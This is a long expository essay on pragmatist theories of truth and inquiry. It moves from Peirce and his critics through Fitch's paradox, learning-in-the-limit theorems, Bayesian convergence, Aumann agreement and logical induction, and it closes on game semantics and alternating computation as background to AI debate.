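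Misak's reading avoids these problems, because what people must assume to inquire doesn't have to hold of every truth. Howat's *Regulative Assumptions, Hinge Propositions and the Peircean Conception of Truth* (2013) develops this reading with an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein thought that people hold some beliefs without any evidence more certain than the beliefs themselves. If he began to doubt his own name, for example, he could no longer trust any of his other judgments. Philosophers call such beliefs hinge propositions, because other beliefs turn on them as a door turns on its hinges. Howat thinks one hinge proposition is that enough inquiry would lead people to believe any given truth. Nobody can prove it, but anyone who doubted it would have no reason to investigate anything.

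Klemick replies that inquirers often doubt whether a question has an answer they could find, and still carry on perfectly well. Peirce himself did not think that needing something to be true is evidence for it. He said that he might need to have $500 in the bank because he had written cheques for that amount, but that the need had never affected his balance.

On Klemick's reading, inquirers have a reasonable hope instead. Howat had doubted that anyone could explain what makes a hope reasonable without appealing to the kind of evidence that supports a belief. Klemick answers with Peirce's example of a general who must capture a position or see his country ruined. The general may have no evidence that he can capture it, but he will certainly fail unless he plans as though he can, and so much is at stake that he is right to do so.

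Hope doesn't always justify acting in this way. Someone who buys one of ten tickets in a lottery for $1 million can reasonably hope to win, but shouldn't make a down payment on a mansion before the draw, since doing so won't improve the odds. Klemick thinks inquiry is more like the general's case. People can't find out anything unless they investigate, and without knowledge they can't judge which actions are reasonable. They also couldn't have evidence that no truths are within reach, because that evidence would itself be something they had found out.

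The argument gives people a good reason to inquire without requiring them to hope they will find out how many times Harold sneezed. But it also makes the disputed account of truth unnecessary. Klemick accepts this and concludes that inquirers don't need a rule that truths must be discoverable. Howat tries to keep more of Peirce's view. In a later paper on Hookway, he worries that if Peirce's claim is only about what inquirers must assume, it may not be about truth at all. He suggests reading it as a norm of assertion, a rule for what people may properly assert. On this reading, "Harold sneezed four times" could be true, but it would be a mistake to assert it without a reason to expect that inquiry would bear it out.

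### If every truth can be known, every truth is known

Lost facts are a problem because the evidence is gone. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that raises a problem even if all the evidence survives. It starts from the claim that every truth is knowable, meaning that somebody could know it. Dabay (2016), in *Knowability, the end of inquiry, and epistemic hope*, argues that Peirce has to accept this claim, because if inquiry would lead people to believe a truth, they must be able to believe it, and a belief that rests on good enough inquiry is knowledge.

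Kp means "somebody at some time knows that p". The proof assumes that anyone who knows a conjunction knows both of its parts, and that whatever people know is true.

1. Suppose that somebody knows the following: p is true, and nobody ever knows that p. In symbols, K(p and not-Kp).
2. Anyone who knows both parts knows each part, so Kp and K(not-Kp).
3. Whatever people know is true, so K(not-Kp) gives not-Kp.
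4. Kp and not-Kp contradict each other. It is therefore impossible for anybody to know that (p and not-Kp).
5. Now assume that every truth is knowable. If (p and not-Kp) were true, it would be possible to know it.
6. By step 4, this is impossible, so (p and not-Kp) is not true.
7. Therefore, if p is true, somebody knows it at some time. Nothing in the proof depends on which statement p is, so this holds for every truth.

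Suppose a jar holds seven coins and nobody ever counts them, though anyone could. The statement "there are seven coins in the jar and nobody ever knows it" is then true but unknowable, because anyone who learned the first half would make the second half false.

Dabay lists four kinds of reply: weakening the claim that every truth is knowable, rejecting one of the rules of logic in the proof, restricting the use of a rule, and accepting the conclusion. George Berkeley could have accepted it, since he believed that God perceives everything. Dabay thinks that Peirce's early account leaves only this last option. Peirce could say that inquirers who would exist if inquiry continued are real in their own way, and that they know every truth. But this fails to separate what people actually know from what they would know, a distinction Peirce wanted to keep.

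Dabay therefore weakens the claim to say that every truth is justifiable. This blocks the proof at step 3, since people can have good reasons to believe something false. In 1997, Neil Tennant proposed restricting the claim to statements that people could know without contradiction. The restricted claim still covers statements about the speed of light and the number of coins, but not the statement that nobody ever knows the number. This restriction is sensible, but it means that being knowable is no longer part of what it is to be true, because some truths are not knowable.

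### "Ideal inquiry never takes place"

Peirce's change from "will" to "would" protected his account against the possibility that people might stop inquiring, but exposed it to what Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy in 1978. The fallacy is to explain a statement by what would happen under a certain condition when bringing about that condition would change whether the statement is true. Suppose an empty room is defined as one where anyone who went in to check would find nobody. Anyone who goes in finds at least themselves, so by this definition no room is ever empty.

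In 1982 Alvin Plantinga used an argument of this kind against theories that explain truth by ideal acceptance, and Crispin Wright later examined it in detail. One such theory says that a statement is true exactly when inquirers would believe it if ideal inquiry took place. The argument applies this theory to the statement "ideal inquiry never takes place".

1. By the proposal, this statement is true exactly when inquirers would believe it if ideal inquiry took place.
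2. If ideal inquiry took place, the inquirers would not believe that it never does. They would be carrying it out, and they would hardly overlook the fact.
3. So the statement "ideal inquiry never takes place" is not true.
4. So ideal inquiry does take place at some time.

Defining the word "true" cannot establish that ideal inquiry will happen. Definitions should hold in all possible circumstances, and if this one does, ideal inquiry takes place in all of them, which is an even worse result. Giving up the claim that agreement guarantees truth doesn't help, because the argument needs only the claim that inquiry would lead people to believe whatever is true.

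One repair applies the condition to the whole definition, so that if ideal inquiry took place, the true statements would be exactly those that inquirers believed. This version no longer implies that ideal inquiry happens, but it describes truth only in circumstances where it does. It therefore doesn't explain what truth is in the actual world, where nobody completes such an inquiry.

Another repair is to exclude statements about inquiry itself. That works for the melting point of lead, which is the same whether or not anyone investigates it. But inquiry can also affect the truth of statements that aren't about inquiry. If no inquirer's death ever ended the investigation, "the human race will die out" might be false for that reason alone. The exclusion therefore has to cover every statement whose truth would depend on the inquiry, and identifying them takes knowledge of how the world works.

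### Putnam, Wright and Habermas

Some philosophers who accepted many of these objections still wanted to explain truth through justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) groups such accounts by their shared interest in how truth relates to practices such as inquiry and assertion, though the accounts differ over what has to be ideal.

Hilary Putnam idealized the circumstances in which a person judges a statement. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he described truth as idealized rational acceptability, meaning that a true statement is one people could rationally accept in ideal conditions. He later explained that each statement has its own ideal conditions, and that he did not mean one perfect state of knowledge in which every question has its answer. For the statement "there is a chair in my study", ideal conditions are being in the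 study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head, and many people are in conditions like these every day.

Putnam's version avoids Rorty's objection to a final audience and fits Putnam's view that people describe the world for many purposes. Putnam thought that Peirce wanted all inquirers, including extraterrestrials, to converge on one complete theory, which would have no place for colours or lamps. Hookway disputes this reading. Peirce needed agreement only among people who investigate the same question, and in 1902 he described lamps as a real class because they serve a common human purpose.

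By his Dewey Lectures of 1994, Putnam had given up the idea that truth is idealized acceptability. To say which conditions are good for judging whether there is a chair in the study, a person needs facts about light, eyes and chairs, and must already be able to think about these things. Putnam also came to believe that some statements could be true even if nobody could ever verify them. One of his examples was that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials. If there are none, the universe may be too large for anyone to find out. Putnam now relied on what he called natural realism, the everyday view that people perceive external things directly. Hookway points out that Peirce had made a similar change after 1880. Peirce came to think that people are directly aware of things as external, so he no longer needed the final opinion to explain what "real" means.

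In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright did without ideal conditions. He called a statement superassertible if people have, or could get, a justification for it that would survive any amount of further checking and any improvement in their information. This differs from Peirce's account in the order of the quantifiers, as in Legg's reply to Johnston. Wright requires a stage of inquiry whose justification holds up at every later stage, but not a last stage at which all the evidence is in.

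As a result, the claim "ideal inquiry never takes place" causes no special difficulty. People may already have good reason to believe it, and that reason could survive each further check, because no finite number of checks is an ideal inquiry. Harold's sneezes remain a problem, since nobody could now justify any particular number. Wright thought truth might be superassertibility in areas where a truth beyond all possible evidence makes no sense, but he did not claim this for every area. Humour is a plausible example, because it's hard to imagine a funny joke whose humour nobody could ever detect.

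Jürgen Habermas idealized the discussion instead. In a 1973 essay, he explained truth as what everyone would agree on in an ideal speech situation. In that situation, anyone able to take part may do so, all participants have the same chance to make claims and to question those of others, and nothing puts pressure on them except the better argument. These conditions exclude Russell's persecutors by definition, but they allow shared ignorance. A perfectly free and equal meeting of astronomers in the year 1000 would probably have agreed that the sun goes round the earth. Peirce had objected to the a priori method on similar grounds. Adding the best possible evidence to the conditions would help, but the account would then depend mostly on the evidence rather than on how the discussion is conducted.

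Habermas also changed his mind, accepting in *Truth and Justification* (1999) that even a statement with the best possible justification could be false, because its truth depends on a world that the participants did not make. He kept his earlier account for moral rightness. He thought there were no independent moral facts that could make a moral agreement wrong, so he held that a norm is right if everyone it affects could accept it in such a discussion.

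### One domain at a time

Even after these objections, truth and agreement remain connected, but how closely depends on the subject. For colours the connection is close. Peirce wrote in 1904 that to call a rose red is to say that it will look red to a normal eye in daylight. If the rose is red, people who look at it properly will agree that it is, and if they agree that it is, they are unlikely to be wrong, as long as the daylight doesn't change the rose.

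Calculation works almost as well, for a different reason. In 1903 Frank Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the multiplication. Given enough time and care, people will settle on the correct answer, and the rules of arithmetic explain why the answer they settle on is correct.

The link between truth and agreement is weaker in history, in both directions. Harold's sneezes show that a truth about the past can leave no evidence. Historians can also agree on something false. Suppose that the monks of an abbey forged a charter and destroyed every document that contradicted it. Later historians might accept the charter for ever, for what seem to be good reasons. To infer truth from agreement, a historian has to argue that the surviving evidence comes from sources unlikely to share a fault. A historian can make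 that argument using coins, tree rings and letters written by enemies, but not using a single archive.

In ethics, even the aim of the argument is in dispute. In 1901 Peirce imagined a moralist describing an ideal that people find more and more satisfying as their moral nature develops. He thought statements about the ideal might then be true without matching any separate reality. Hookway wonders whether a different ideal would have won if a different moralist had captured people's attention. If so, agreement would show only which moralist had spoken first or best. Anyone who wants agreement to mean more needs to show that people would reach the same ideal from any starting point.

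Scientific generalizations raise a further problem, because no finite set of observations can cover everything they imply. A claim about all ravens can fit every observation so far and still be false, or be true although nobody ever sees every raven. Whether inquirers would eventually settle on the right answer depends on the question and the order in which the evidence could arrive. Mathematicians have proved theorems about when they would.

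## What can be learned in the limit: theorems from 1949 to 2016

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify induction, the practice of expecting the future to follow the pattern of the past. Logic doesn't guarantee that a pattern will continue, and defending induction by its past success uses induction again. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted both points but thought Hume had asked for too much. He compared the inquirer to a man with a grave disease whose doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but knows that nothing else could. The man still has good reason to have the operation.

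Reichenbach held that induction aims to find the limit of a frequency. Suppose someone records whether it rains each day and always estimates the long-run share of rainy days as the share so far. If that share has a limit, the estimates converge on it, because they are the observed shares. Reichenbach set out this argument at length in a 1949 book on probability. It requires only that a limit exist, and not the fair draws that Peirce's sampling argument required. If there is no limit, every other method will also fail to find one.

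Many bad methods pass the same test. Reichenbach noted that a rule can add a correction to the observed share and still converge to the limit, as long as the correction shrinks to zero. For example, a forecaster could project 30 percent for the first million days, regardless of the weather, and then project the observed share. This rule also converges to the limit, but its forecasts are worthless for about the first 2,700 years. Reichenbach preferred the plain rule because it carries the smallest risk, but he thought the choice wasn't very important, since all these rules converge to the same value. The choice does matter to anyone who needs a good forecast before the rules converge.

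According to Kelly's *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, Reichenbach's defence has almost no followers in philosophy today, but it led to learning theory. Learning theorists combine his standard, success in the limit, with the theory of computation. They ask which questions have a method that is sure to settle them eventually and which do not.

### Guessing whether a program will halt

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt or run forever. Sixteen years before *Reason, Truth and History*, Hilary Putnam asked what a machine could decide if it could change its answer any finite number of times and only the last answer had to be right (*Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, 1965). E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same journal issue.

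Under this looser standard, the halting problem is easy. The machine prints "never halts" and starts running the program. If the program halts, the machine prints "halts" and stops, so it changes its answer at most once. The answer is right from the start if the program runs forever, and if the program halts after ten million steps, the answer is wrong until then and right afterward.

The answer "halts" is certain, because the machine has run the program to its end, but the answer "never halts" is always open to revision, because the program could halt at the next step. Putnam remarks that even at the end of the series "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". A better method couldn't remove this uncertainty. If a method always signalled reliably when its answer was final, anyone could wait for the signal and read off the answer. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing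 proved impossible. Similarly, inquirers could already hold the final opinion on a question and have no way to tell that it is final.

"All ravens are black" works like "never halts". Someone who believes it until they see a raven of another colour will change their mind at most once and end up right, provided they eventually see every raven.

Some questions require a machine to change its answer more often. One example is whether an even number of the programs on a list halt. A machine can start with "even" and switch its answer each time another program halts, so a list of a thousand programs may take a thousand changes. Putnam studied the questions that a machine can settle with some fixed maximum number of changes for every input. No fixed maximum is enough for the example above if the list can be of any length. When there is a fixed maximum, the user knows that the answer is final once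 the machine has made that many changes.

### A question that no method settles

Other questions, such as whether a program halts on every input, are too hard even for this kind of method. Suppose a method G could settle this question by producing, for any program, an endless series of "yes" or "no" answers that are all correct from some point on. A programmer could then write a program D that contains G and, by a standard technique, a copy of its own text. Given a number n, D applies G to D itself, looks through the answers from the nth onward, and halts if it finds a "no".

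1. If G's answers about D settle on "yes", there is a point after which "no" never appears. For any n beyond that point D searches forever, so D doesn't halt on every input, and "yes" is wrong.
2. If the answers settle on "no", D finds a "no" wherever it starts looking. It therefore halts on every input, and "no" is wrong.
3. So G's answers about D either settle on the wrong one or never settle.

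Putnam showed that a machine can settle a question in the limit exactly when both "yes" and "no" are equivalent to statements of the form "there is an a such that, for every b, R(a, b)", where a program can check R. The machine tests candidates for a for both answers and strikes one out when it finds a b for which R fails. At each stage it gives the answer whose earliest surviving candidate comes first. Some candidate for the true answer survives forever, while every candidate for the false answer eventually fails, so the machine settles on the true answer.

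Logicians call this class Δ⁰₂, and *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* traces the modern form of the result to Joseph Shoenfield. Δ⁰₂ is also the class of problems that a computer could solve outright if it could look up the answer to any halting question. For "halts on every input", the answer "no" can be stated in the required form, but the answer "yes" cannot: "no" means that there is an input on which the program is still running after every number of steps, and no statement of that form is equivalent to "yes".

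Empirical questions can have this structure too. Suppose that diseases form an endless list and inquirers want to know whether every disease on it has a cure that somebody will eventually find. Finding one cure doesn't show that the other diseases have cures, and a long failure to find a cure doesn't show that there is none. For any method the inquirers use, there is a possible world in which it fails, because new cures turn up only while their answer is "no". If they settle on "yes", they are wrong because the cures stop, and if they settle on "no", they are wrong because every disease eventually gets its cure.

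This means that unlimited time and perfect reasoning aren't enough to guarantee the truth, even if no evidence is ever lost. It doesn't refute Peirce on any single question, though, because somebody who happened to say "yes" from the start might be right.

### Bayesian convergence and its conditions

Inquirers can give probabilities instead of answering "yes" or "no". Bayesians hold that a rational person gives every hypothesis a probability, starting from a prior, the set of probabilities they have before seeing the evidence. When evidence arrives, they multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

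Joseph Doob proved in 1953 that, under this process, a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences that has probability zero (as stated in *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021). Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar theorem in 1982 for hypotheses written in a formal language that includes arithmetic, provided the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. Not all evidence meets this condition. In an example from *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013), an endless record of coin tosses can reveal the coin's bias but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. In both theorems, the prior determines which sequences have probability zero.

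David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people with different priors who see the same data will come to agree, provided they assign probability zero to exactly the same events. Each is certain that, as they see more data, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the whole future will shrink to zero.

An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, simulates a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 11 percent and an optimist who gives it 89 percent. The coin comes up heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 tosses, 386 of them heads, the sceptic gives the next toss a 63.5 percent chance of heads and the optimist 64.7 percent. Their largest gap on questions about the long run, such as whether the eventual share of heads will exceed a certain figure, has fallen from 99 percentage points to 23.

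People's opinions can merge on a falsehood. Suppose a coin is fair, but Ann and Ben have both ruled that out and consider only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 40 percent of the time or 80 percent. Ann starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 40 percent, and Ben with 9 to 1 in favour of 80 percent. They then see 100 tosses, 50 of them heads. For each head and tail together, the first hypothesis gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the second gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each pair multiplies the odds in favour of 40 percent by 1.5, so fifty pairs multiply them by about 640 million. Ann and Ben end up practically certain that heads comes up 40 percent of the time.

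The truth fits the data better than either hypothesis, since it gives each pair a probability of 0.25. But Ann and Ben gave it a prior probability of zero, and zero times any number is zero, so more tosses would only make them more confident in a false hypothesis.

Someone can still learn the truth after giving it a prior probability of zero. If they spread their probability evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, each exact value gets a probability of zero, but every range of values around the truth gets a positive one. Belot cites a 1963 theorem of David Freedman that this is enough to converge on the truth if the process has finitely many possible outcomes. If there are infinitely many, someone can give every such range a positive probability and still, on ordinary data, become nearly certain of one particular falsehood.

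### Certain of success

Belot himself objects that the convergence theorems make Bayesians arrogant. Suppose a Bayesian sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and wants to know whether the number is rational. A number is rational exactly when its digits eventually repeat. An open-minded Bayesian never lets a finite number of digits settle the matter, so somebody could mislead them by showing a repeating pattern until they thought the number was probably rational, then breaking the pattern until they thought it probably wasn't. Alternating like this forever would keep the Bayesian's opinion swinging back and forth.

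Such sequences aren't rare, at least by one mathematical measure of size. If two players take turns adding blocks of digits, a player who wants the Bayesian to fail can always make that happen, whatever the other player does. Belot admits that other open-minded methods do no better on this problem. But unlike users of those methods, Bayesians must give their own failure a probability of zero, so they can't say that their method is the best available but might still fail.

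Belot rejects the suggestion that Bayesians could dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, because each one is an ordinary hypothesis that the data would increasingly support. But a set that is large by his standard can still have a very small probability. Suppose a Bayesian gives probability one half to the digits coming from fair coin tosses and one half to their coming from a list of rational numbers. If either is right, the Bayesian's probability for "rational" will converge to the correct value with probability 1. For it to fail, the digits must come from a different kind of source, perhaps one that reacts to the Bayesian's opinions. Belot disputes that Bayesians may treat such a source as impossible.

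*Deceptive Credences* and Belot both discuss countably additive probabilities. Under countable additivity, the chance that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate chances. *Bayesian Humility* (2022) replies to Belot that Bayesians who drop this requirement are free to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. They could also accept a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every ticket has zero chance of winning, although one must win. Allowing this doubt answers the charge of arrogance, but the convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, so these Bayesians also give up the guarantee that made the theorems attractive.

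### Agreement without the truth

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors and the same evidence. As QuantEcon notes, Robert Aumann considered the reverse case in 1976, people with the same prior and different evidence. He proved that if their probabilities for a statement are common knowledge, the probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

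To prove this, let E be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Ann's probability for the statement is q in every situation consistent with E, so averaging over those situations gives q as the prior probability of the statement given E. The same reasoning with Ben's probability, r, gives r as the prior probability given E. Since they share a prior, q and r are equal.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people can reach this point by announcing their probabilities in turn. In their example, a number from 1 to 9 is drawn at random. Ann learns whether it lies in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Ben learns whether it lies in 1–4, lies in 5–8 or is 9. The number drawn is 1, and they each estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4.

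1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and announces one-third.
2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and announces one-half.
3. Ann learns nothing new from this and repeats one-third.
4. Ben reasons that if the number were 4, his announcement would have told Ann so, and she would have said 1. He rules out 4 and announces one-third.

They now agree, and one-third is also what they would think if they had pooled their evidence. But an exchange can stop much too early. Suppose Ann and Ben each draw a number from 1 to 10 from separate hats, and the statement is "our numbers are different". Whatever number Ann draws, Ben's has a 90 percent chance of being different, and vice versa. They both announce 90 percent, learn nothing from each other and agree at once. If both drew 7, they are 90 percent confident of something false, and they would have learned the truth by telling each other their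 numbers. The theorem guarantees only that their conclusions match, and conclusions can carry much less information than the evidence behind them.

### When changing one's mind has a cost

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models people who, unlike Ann and Ben, mind revising their opinions. Two debaters disagree about several propositions. With three propositions there are eight possible positions, one for each way of calling them true or false, and one of these is the truth. Each debater starts at a random position. The argument "p, therefore q" eliminates every position on which p is true and q is false, and a debater whose position is eliminated moves to the nearest one that remains. In the basic version no argument eliminates the truth, so if the debaters kept arguing until one position was left, both would be right about every proposition.

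Whether they keep going depends on their payoffs, which are

u = w·v − d,

where v is the number of true beliefs a debater holds at the end, d is the number of times they changed their mind about a proposition, and w is the weight they put on truth. With w at 4.5, a debater who ends with two true beliefs after three changes of mind gets 2 × 4.5 − 3 = 6.

If w is low, both debaters refuse to argue because neither gains by engaging alone. On average, half their beliefs are then true, no better than chance. If w is high and the debate is likely to be short, both argue boldly, from things they believe to a conclusion they reject. Each such argument refutes the speaker's own position, which is disruptive but eliminates errors quickly. In intermediate cases, one debater often argues boldly while the other benefits from those efforts and chooses arguments less likely to upset their own beliefs.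 The group is then less accurate than if both had been bold.

In part of the range, the group becomes less accurate when debaters care more about truth. No pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium there, so the debaters choose between strategies at random, as in matching pennies. In equilibrium, each debater's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between their options. When debaters care more about truth, the options that lead to it become more attractive, so their opponents must use unhelpful strategies more often to keep them indifferent.

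Handfield and colleagues also allow some invalid arguments, which can eliminate the truth. More debaters then refuse to take part, and in long debates a stalemate can be better than continuing, because every further argument is another chance to eliminate the truth. The exact calculations cover only three propositions, and the model leaves out the new evidence that real debates bring in. But it shows that people can all want the truth, argue validly and still stop short of it.

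### Prices for unproved statements

Bayesian theory assumes that people already know all the consequences of what they believe. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the definition of π, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real mathematicians have to work such things out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it daily as a separate process lists more theorems. Some AI researchers have compared the algorithm with HCH, the idealized tree of people consulting people.

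Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices, and each must compute its trades in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

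Their algorithm produces one by combining more traders each day into a single firm, giving each a budget, and then finding prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Such prices exist because trades must vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

The price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it when it was high, making at least 20 cents on each cycle and never risking more than the price of one share. The limits are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. For instance, the price of a theorem must approach $1. If it stayed at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then make 10 cents a day.

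The price of an undecidable statement, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, ends up strictly between $0 and $1. If the price approached $0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader could collect any number of shares for less than $1 in total, and no proof would ever rule out that each share was worth $1. This would exploit the market, so the price can't approach $0. The same argument applied to the statement's negation shows that the price can't approach $1.

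The limit can therefore differ from the truth even when a statement is definitely true or false. Some programs never halt, but the axioms don't prove it. For these, Putnam's simple machine correctly outputs "never halts". The probability a logical inductor assigns to such a program halting stays above zero even in the limit, though the probability it assigns on day n to the program halting within, say, 2ⁿ steps approaches zero as n grows. The theorems also don't determine which probability between 0 and 1 an undecidable statement should get, so two logical inductors may converge to different ones.

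Even for provable statements, no program can calculate a deadline by which the price will be close to $1 and stay there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction. With such a program, one could take any statement and search at the same time for a proof and for a day after the deadline when the price is not close to $1. If the statement has a proof, the first search eventually finds it. If it has none, the price settles below $1, and the second search eventually finds such a day. Together the searches would be a general method for deciding what the axioms prove, which cannot exist for axioms strong enough to describe computation.

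## Truth as a winning strategy, from Peirce's logic to the debate proposal of 2018

Peirce's account of inquiry has no last step, but in his work on logic he described a test for sentences that ends after a few moves. Two people with opposite aims choose the objects that the sentence is about, then check it against the facts. AI debate has the same structure, except that it ends with a judge's decision instead of a check against the facts.

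### Who chooses the object

Peirce had a full theory of the words "some" and "every" by 1885, six years after Gottlob Frege, as Odland explains in *Peirce the Logician* (2025). He told an audience in 1898 that the two words differ in who chooses the object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*. If I say that some key opens the cellar door, I may pick the key, but if I say that every key opens it, someone who wants to prove me wrong picks it. Elsewhere Peirce described the speaker as a defender of the sentence and the hearer as its opponent.

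Peirce (1902), in *MS 599*, applies the idea to a colt in the Gospels on which no man had ever sat. The hearers are to imagine that they can get a photograph of the colt at any instant of its life they choose. The sentence that no man had ever sat on it is true if no photograph they could ask for would show a man on its back. It matters that the hearers choose, because a speaker would pick a time when the colt had no rider, and that photograph would prove very little.

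According to *Editors' Introduction* (Marion and Pietarinen, 2013), the idea lay in Peirce's papers until the 1980s. By then other logicians had found it independently. In the late 1950s Leon Henkin used a game of this kind to explain infinitely long sentences, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended it to the rest of elementary logic.

Suppose a house has three doors and three keys.

| Door | Keys that open it |
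|---|---|
| Front | brass, steel |
| Back | steel |
| Cellar | iron |

The sentence is "for every door there is a key that opens it", and a defender and an opponent play it like this.

1. The sentence starts with "every", so the opponent chooses a door and picks the cellar. That leaves "there is a key that opens the cellar door".
2. This starts with "there is", so the defender chooses a key and picks the iron one. That leaves "the iron key opens the cellar door".
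3. Nobody has anything left to choose, so they try the key. It turns, and the defender wins.

To show that the sentence is true, the defender needs a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the other player does. Here the plan is to answer "front" with brass, "back" with steel and "cellar" with iron. A single win isn't enough, because if somebody had lost the iron key, the sentence would be false, but the defender would still beat an opponent who carelessly chose the front door.

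The order of the words determines who moves first. In "there is a key that opens every door", the defender has to name a key before the opponent names a door. The opponent answers the steel key with the cellar door, the brass key with the back door and the iron key with the front door. None of these keys opens the door it is paired with, so this time the opponent has the winning strategy and the sentence is false.

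Hintikka added rules for the other logical words. For "and", the opponent chooses which half to test; for "or", the defender chooses; and for "not", the players swap roles. The defender then has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true by Alfred Tarski's definition from the early 1930s, which analyzes a sentence one quantifier at a time and involves no players. If there are infinitely many doors, this equivalence depends on the axiom of choice, because a strategy must specify one key for each door and the axiom guarantees that such a list exists.

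In any game of this kind, one of the players must have a winning strategy, as Ernst Zermelo knew in 1913. We can find out which player by working backward from the end. We first mark every final position with its winner, then go to the positions one move earlier. If it is the defender's turn and some move leads to a position marked for the defender, we mark this one for the defender too. Otherwise we mark it for the opponent. We do the same for the opponent's turns, with the roles reversed, and continue back to the start. The method works if the game has a fixed maximum length and both players see every move. If the defender had to choose a key without knowing which door the opponent had chosen, there might be no winning strategy for either player.

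Some philosophers doubt that such games explain anything. In a symposium with Krabbe, Wilfrid Hodges argues that the games are valuable as helpful metaphors, not as analyses of what logical words mean. Hintikka suggested thinking of the opponent as a hostile Nature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Nature's motives make no difference to whether the sentence is true. The game also takes for granted what it is for the iron key to open the cellar door. This would not have troubled Peirce, who wrote in the manuscript about the colt that a proposition is true if it accords with a real state of things. His game keeps that outside standard and reduces a question about the whole house to whether one key opens one lock.

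### When nobody tries the key

Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed a different game, also starting in the late 1950s. A proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it. The rules for "every", "some" and other logical words look much like Hintikka's, but the proponent may state a simple sentence only if the opponent has already stated it, and nobody checks at the end whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) counts this restriction on the proponent among the clearest differences from Hintikka's approach.

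In this game the proponent can't defend "for every door there is a key that opens it". The opponent asks about the cellar door, and the proponent may not reply that the iron key opens it, because the opponent hasn't said so. But the proponent can defend "if there is a key that opens every door, then for every door there is a key that opens it".

1. The opponent challenges the thesis by granting its first half, that there is a key that opens every door.
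2. The proponent states the second half.
3. The opponent picks the cellar. The proponent says that there is a key for it, and the opponent asks which.
4. The proponent can't answer yet, and asks which key opens every door. The opponent has to name one, and says brass.
5. The proponent asks about the brass key and the cellar. The opponent has to say that the brass key opens the cellar door.
6. The proponent repeats this as the answer to the question in step 3. The opponent has no moves left and loses.

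The brass key does not open the cellar door, so the proponent has won with a false statement. This is not a flaw in the game, because the thesis was only about what follows from what. A winning strategy here means that the thesis is valid (true by logic alone), regardless of which keys open which doors.

The theses the proponent can defend also depend on the rules of argument. Suppose the thesis is "the iron key opens the cellar door, or it doesn't", and the opponent asks which. The proponent may not state the first half before the opponent does, so the proponent says that the key doesn't open the door, and the opponent objects that it does. The proponent could now defend the thesis by going back and choosing the first half, but Lorenzen's usual rules let a player answer only the latest open challenge, so the proponent loses. These rules give intuitionistic logic, which does not accept every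 sentence of the form "p or not p". Relaxing the rule about answers gives classical logic.

Rahman and Tulenheimo's *From games to dialogues and back* establishes an exact connection between Hintikka's games and dialogues that start from hypotheses. For example, if the opponent begins a dialogue by conceding which key opens which door, the proponent can rely on those concessions, even if they are false, instead of trying the locks as Hintikka's players would.

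### Games as a measure of difficulty

With three doors, anyone can see who has the winning strategy. But if two players take turns making 100 moves in total, with two options each time, there are 2^100 possible plays, and marking them all from the end backwards would take far too long. Computer scientists used the difficulty of working out who wins such games to measure how hard problems are.

In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published *Alternation*, about an imaginary computer with two kinds of step. At an existential step, like a defender's move, it accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance, and at a universal step, like an opponent's move, it accepts only if every continuation does. With existential steps alone, such a machine solves in polynomial time exactly the problems in NP. They proved that with both kinds of step it solves in polynomial time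 exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those an ordinary algorithm can solve using polynomial memory.

The machine can't do more than this because an ordinary algorithm can work through the tree of plays one branch at a time. It needs to store only the current branch, perhaps 100 choices, and can erase each branch after finishing it.

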